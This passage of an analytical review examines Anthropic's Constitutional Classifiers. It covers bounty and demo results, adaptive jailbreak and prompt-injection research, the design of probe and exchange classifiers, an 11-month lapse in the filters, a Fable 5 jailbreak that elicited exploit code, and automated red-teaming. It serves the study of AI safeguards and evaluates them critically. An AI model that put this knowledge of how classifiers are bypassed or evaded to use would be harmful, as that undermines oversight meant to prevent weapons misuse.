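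The first reason is convincing if the attacker is a novice, but less so if the attacker has enough training to judge the chemistry. The second depends on Anthropic noticing the attack. Monitoring for repeated blocks should help against someone still searching for a jailbreak, because the search sets off the classifiers. It would help less against someone who got a working jailbreak from someone else and never triggered a block.

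### Who decides what is universal

Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak, set the rules, built the grader and judged the entries. Under its definition, the company could report only one universal jailbreak, even though four entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions. This strengthened Willison's objection to ignoring partial jailbreaks, since eight answers are just as dangerous whether they took one method or several.

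The best reply is that a universal method would probably also work on a ninth question, while someone with a separate trick for each question would have to find another. That difference matters if making a weapon requires dozens of answers. Anthropic also cited criteria in its contest guidelines and paid for all four successes. It disclosed all four, so readers who prefer a broader definition can apply it.

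The contest set a higher bar than the paper's definition, and a higher bar makes it easier to report that nobody has passed. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a domain, but the demo required all eight. The two people who stopped at seven might have met the paper's definition if they had used a single method throughout. Cunningham and colleagues kept the stricter test in January 2026, when they reported that no attack on the redesigned system had drawn answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's.

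Anthropic later moved towards a graded measure, at least for cybersecurity. In a 2026 post about safeguards for its model Claude Fable 5, it acknowledged that there was no agreed framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It proposed a scale based on universality and three other factors: how much capability the attacker gains, how much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and how easily other people could obtain it. Even so, Anthropic continued to use the older measure. Willison noted in 2026 that the company was still claiming that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, another of its models.

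### The 3,000 hours and the prototype

The best-known result, more than 3,000 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, came from the prototype, which was too restrictive to deploy. Sharma and colleagues cautioned that replaying bounty prompts against the improved classifiers might not be representative, because participants had aimed those prompts at a different system. The demo partly addressed this problem by letting people attack a guarded model directly, but Anthropic did not report how many harmless requests the demo refused.

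It is tempting to conclude that the demo version was weaker than the prototype, since it fell and the prototype did not. The numbers are too small to show this. Suppose that universal jailbreaks turn up at random, at a steady average of one per 3,700 hours, as in the demo. The closed bounty lasted an estimated 4,720 hours, so the chance that it would find none is

e^(−4,720/3,700) ≈ 28%

A system exactly as weak as the one in the demo would therefore have survived the bounty more than a quarter of the time. The rate is also hard to estimate from one discovery. Under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the average effort runs from about 660 to about 146,000 hours.

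The two contests were less alike than even this calculation implies. They used different questions and feedback rules, and the calculation counts an hour from an expert the same as an hour from a beginner. The totals also add up the hours of people who were working at the same time, so they don't show how long one capable attacker would need. The winning team's own hours would be a better guide to that.

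Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026, blurs the difference between the contests. It says that participants in "a bug bounty program" found one universal jailbreak. The 2025 post uses that name for the closed programme, but participants there found none, so the 2026 sentence does not mean that someone broke the prototype in that programme. It most likely refers to the public demo, where participants did find one universal jailbreak. Calling the demo a bug bounty is defensible, because Anthropic ran the prizes through HackerOne, which calls them bounties. The 2026 post does not identify the programme, however, and could also mean an invite-only bounty that Anthropic ran until 18 May 2025.

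### Attackers who adapt

The attacks behind the 4.4% result could not adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much adaptation can matter. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack suited to each of 12 recent defences. Their automated methods proposed an attack, scored the outcome and used the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

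Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. MetaSecAlign, for example, trains a model to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads, such as an email. Attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark and 96% of the time once the researchers had adapted them.

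Four of the 12 defences were filters that check text separately from the main model, as Constitutional Classifiers do. The automated attack, which had access to each filter's confidence score, succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. The researchers found that stacking several filters did not solve the problem.

The study did not test Constitutional Classifiers, and there are reasons to expect a different success rate against them. Three of the four filters it tested were versions of BERT, an older, much smaller kind of language model. The filter tests also used prompt injection, where a malicious instruction can look like a routine one, such as a request to delete a file. Detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon are harder to disguise without making them less useful. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often Anthropic's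 classifiers would fail, though it does give strong reason not to rely on any success rate from a fixed set of attacks.

Anthropic's figure may also be slightly too favorable. Sharma and colleagues chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset. If they used the same attacks for the final test, the system had an advantage, though probably a small one, since there were only two thresholds to adjust.

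The objection does not apply to the closed bounty or the demo, where people could adapt their attacks as much as they liked. Nasr and colleagues give a good reason to put more weight on such contests. On a selected set of tasks, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every task. They recommend that developers tell human attackers how a defence works and make it easy for outsiders to try it. Anthropic had described the defence's architecture to participants in the closed bounty, and the demo was open to the public.

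But the study uses a different standard of robustness from Anthropic's. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power and ask whether any attack can break the defence. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could defeat it in a day. By that standard, the demo showed that the system was not robust. Anthropic argues that making attacks harder and slower reduces the number of people who succeed. This makes sense for novices who would give up after a few days, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The added difficulty offers much less protection against a well-funded group, or against anyone once a working method has spread.

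### One subject and eight questions

The demo covered only chemical weapons, so only the prototype faced human attackers on the full range of CBRN subjects. In both contests, people asked a chatbot questions that Anthropic had chosen. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open how well the classifiers would work in other settings.

Anthropic says a new constitution can extend the method to another subject, but the classifiers may not be as accurate there. Chemical weapons are a relatively favourable case because few people have an innocent need for detailed production instructions. In its post on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes cybersecurity as particularly challenging because attackers and defenders use the same skills. To be more confident of catching harmful requests, it set the classifiers to block many harmless ones as well. A developer extending the method to a subject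 like that would need to test it again with people and measure the false alarms again.

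## May 2025 to December 2026: deployment, redesign and new failures

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to ship with Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic had not yet established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it had decided beforehand to protect its next and most advanced model either way, because it wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to refine them in use.

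Anthropic argued in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that the protections met its Responsible Scaling Policy. AI Safety Level 3 is the policy's name for the stronger safeguards required above its CBRN threshold. The policy called for robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic took this to mean that it should identify the most likely ways a model could help someone obtain a CBRN weapon and put significant obstacles in the way of each, but it acknowledged that others could read the policy as requiring more.

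Anthropic worried most about a novice who finds a universal jailbreak online and uses it to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months. When it activated the protections, Anthropic said they were not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks. It also acknowledged that they protected less against someone who needed only a little help, and that it could not be confident how common such cases would be.

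Anthropic used several other measures alongside the classifiers. Slower classifiers could review conversations afterwards. Outside firms watched forums and black markets for working jailbreaks, and a standing bounty paid $1,500 to $26,000 for universal ones. Customers with a legitimate need could apply to use a model without the blocking.

The February demo had tested a different system from the one Anthropic deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller and set to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust as a result. It used automated tests to show that they were not less robust. On a set of strong attacks from earlier bounty testing, the new classifiers blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming. That is encouraging, but people had designed those attacks against an early version of the classifiers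 and could not adapt them to the new one.

Anthropic also estimated how long the successful entrants in the demo had worked: at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average.

Anthropic also argued that it could repair its defenses quickly. It had a model write variations on jailbreaks from the first half of its red-teaming data, trained a classifier on them, and tested the classifier on the second half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation an hour or two, though deployment could take days.

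Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year. Such intermittent access would hinder someone who needs steady help for months, but would hardly affect someone who can get everything useful in one session and save the answers.

### A classifier that reads both sides

The original design judged prompts and answers separately, and attackers found ways to split or disguise harmful content so that neither looked harmful on its own. Disguising content also makes the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by testing Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using two such attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing among the four possible answers would score 25%, so the milder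 attack removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the harsher one about 85%. The researchers found the difference between the two worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

Their redesign, Constitutional Classifiers++, began with an "exchange classifier", which scores the prompt, then repeatedly scores the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated. It used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce this, the team first added a smaller classifier that passed only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier, then replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

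A probe uses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. As Claude processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t stands for the activations at token t, W for the weights and b for a constant. A standard function converts the score z_t into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The researchers calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with only 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

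Training the probe raised a difficulty, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can open with the same innocent words, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate during that opening. The team made two changes. They averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token could not set off an alarm, and they gave each token's penalty this weight:

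w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ), summed over all scored tokens s

z̄_t is the averaged score, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weight depends on it. A token with a score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. An opening that the probe considers harmless adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm adds a great deal. This serves much the same purpose as the running maximum in the 2025 output classifier, but it spreads the correction over more than one token.

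In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. For example, the probe was more likely to flag harmless scientific requests, but it caught attacks that the classifier missed. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), Google DeepMind independently published a very similar design in the same month.

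### How much better the new system is

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses found | Per thousand attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
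| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the best-supported improvement. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4's traffic, compared with the 23.7% that the 2025 classifiers added.

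Anthropic also advertised an 87% fall in refusals. That compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, which was the increase in refusals that a chemical-weapons filter caused in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In the researchers' own comparison, the previous generation's rate was 0.073% on live traffic, which makes the fall about 32%. Refusals rose compared with the two intermediate systems. The 0.05% comes from a month of "shadow deployment", which usually means that a system scores real traffic without acting on the result.

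One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts sounds like a clear gain in robustness. But at the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would have turned up only about 3.7 weaknesses, and the probability of finding one or none would have been

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

The previous generation's rate is itself uncertain, since it rests on 13 discoveries. Allowing for that raises the probability to about 15%.

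Pooling the results gives somewhat stronger evidence. The three newer systems, which all judge the answer together with the prompt, had a combined 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts. If their true rate were the same as the previous generation's, a result at least this favourable would occur about 4% of the time. This supports judging the prompt and answer together, but not the claim that the final version is more robust than the two before it. The pooled comparison is still rough, because the questions, rewards and guarded models varied between tests, and repeated attempts by one person are not independent.

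Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. At the 2025 demo's rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in that time would be about 63%.

Cunningham and colleagues also disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of the system with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and substantial effort. Bounty participants had found no jailbreak of that system that produced answers to all eight questions with detail similar to an unguarded model's, but their failure did not mean that stronger attackers would fail. The researchers did not report whether the same experts had tried the final version.

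### Eleven months without the filters

The results of all these tests apply only when the classifiers are on, but for 11 months they were off for one large stream of traffic. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in an August 2026 risk report, which Constantin (2026) described in detail in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic's monitoring had no data from which to detect the lapse. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic conceded that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

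Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 of the other 440 came from deliberate red teaming, leaving 62. This is fairly reassuring, though a check of only the contractors' messages could have missed disguised requests, the weakness the exchange classifier was built to fix. But people whose requests weren't blocked had less reason to disguise them.

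Anthropic had anticipated failures of this kind in its 2025 safeguards report, though it expected them to be rare. It wrote that it would treat any period when its output classifiers were down, and harmful questions got answers as a result, as worse than a period when universal jailbreaks were available. The lapse affected far fewer people than a public jailbreak would, but it lasted 11 straight months, and Anthropic had planned for interruptions of a few days.

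In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the lapse is worrying mainly because it suggests there may be other undiscovered mistakes. He adds that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them rather than defeated them. The software fault in the closed 2024 bounty was one such case. The August report also describes a few contractors who obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

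### A jailbreak leads to export controls

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had the strongest safeguards the company had yet applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity work.

Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.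 The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that Anthropic disagreed with the order and called the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not already get, although this evidence comes from the company with the most to lose. Anthropic had spent two years measuring whether jailbreaks were universal, but a non-universal one was enough to take its newest models offline for almost three weeks.

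Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Adapted versions of a technique are much harder to block than the known one, so this figure is a poor guide to how well the classifier would block them. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so users still got an answer.

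Anthropic had made an even cruder trade-off in biology, where it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The update showed the flexibility that Anthropic had claimed for the method in 2025, but Fable 5 still passes on questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says the model is not yet usable for professional biology research.

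### Rating and reporting jailbreaks

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft its severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale runs from 0 (no practical concern) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers add up the scores for the scale's four factors. They can raise the resulting level if it seems too low, but they cannot lower it.

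A jailbreak that gives an attacker no new capability is rated 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time could have been serious, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The rule is reasonable, but it supports Anthropic's side of the argument about the Amazon report. It also makes ratings temporary, because they depend on what other tools can do at the time.

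Publishing a jailbreak can also raise its severity on this scale, because a technique that is already public gets the highest score for ease of obtaining it. A technique that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, can score 0. Many-shot jailbreaking might have scored highly even if it had been kept secret, because the scale counts a technique that is very easy to find as though it were public. One of Anthropic's reasons for publishing many-shot jailbreaking in 2024 was similar.

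Anthropic's practice has become more formal since then. In January 2026 it again described weaknesses openly, this time alongside a redesign meant to address them. After the Fable 5 episode, it opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks, began setting up a team to monitor key reporting channels around the clock, and promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing.

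### Automated attackers overtake the bounty

Anthropic had also aimed to find more substantial jailbreaks internally than its bounty participants found combined. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it reported meeting this goal with an automated system. It compared the system with bounties it had run from April to September on its biological weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

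Only a year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people outperformed automated attacks, so this is a large change. It helps defenders, since Anthropic can now test a classifier thoroughly in two days. However, Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and its update did not report whether any of the attacks were universal. The outside evidence from government testers is mixed. Anthropic says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", while thezvi concludes from the August risk report that the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

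The result also weakens the case for measuring robustness in hours of human effort. Successful entrants in 2025 needed 50 hours on average, which would deter many novices. But if an automated system can outperform the best entrants in a day or two, the obstacle for an attacker becomes getting access to such a system and the computing power to run it.
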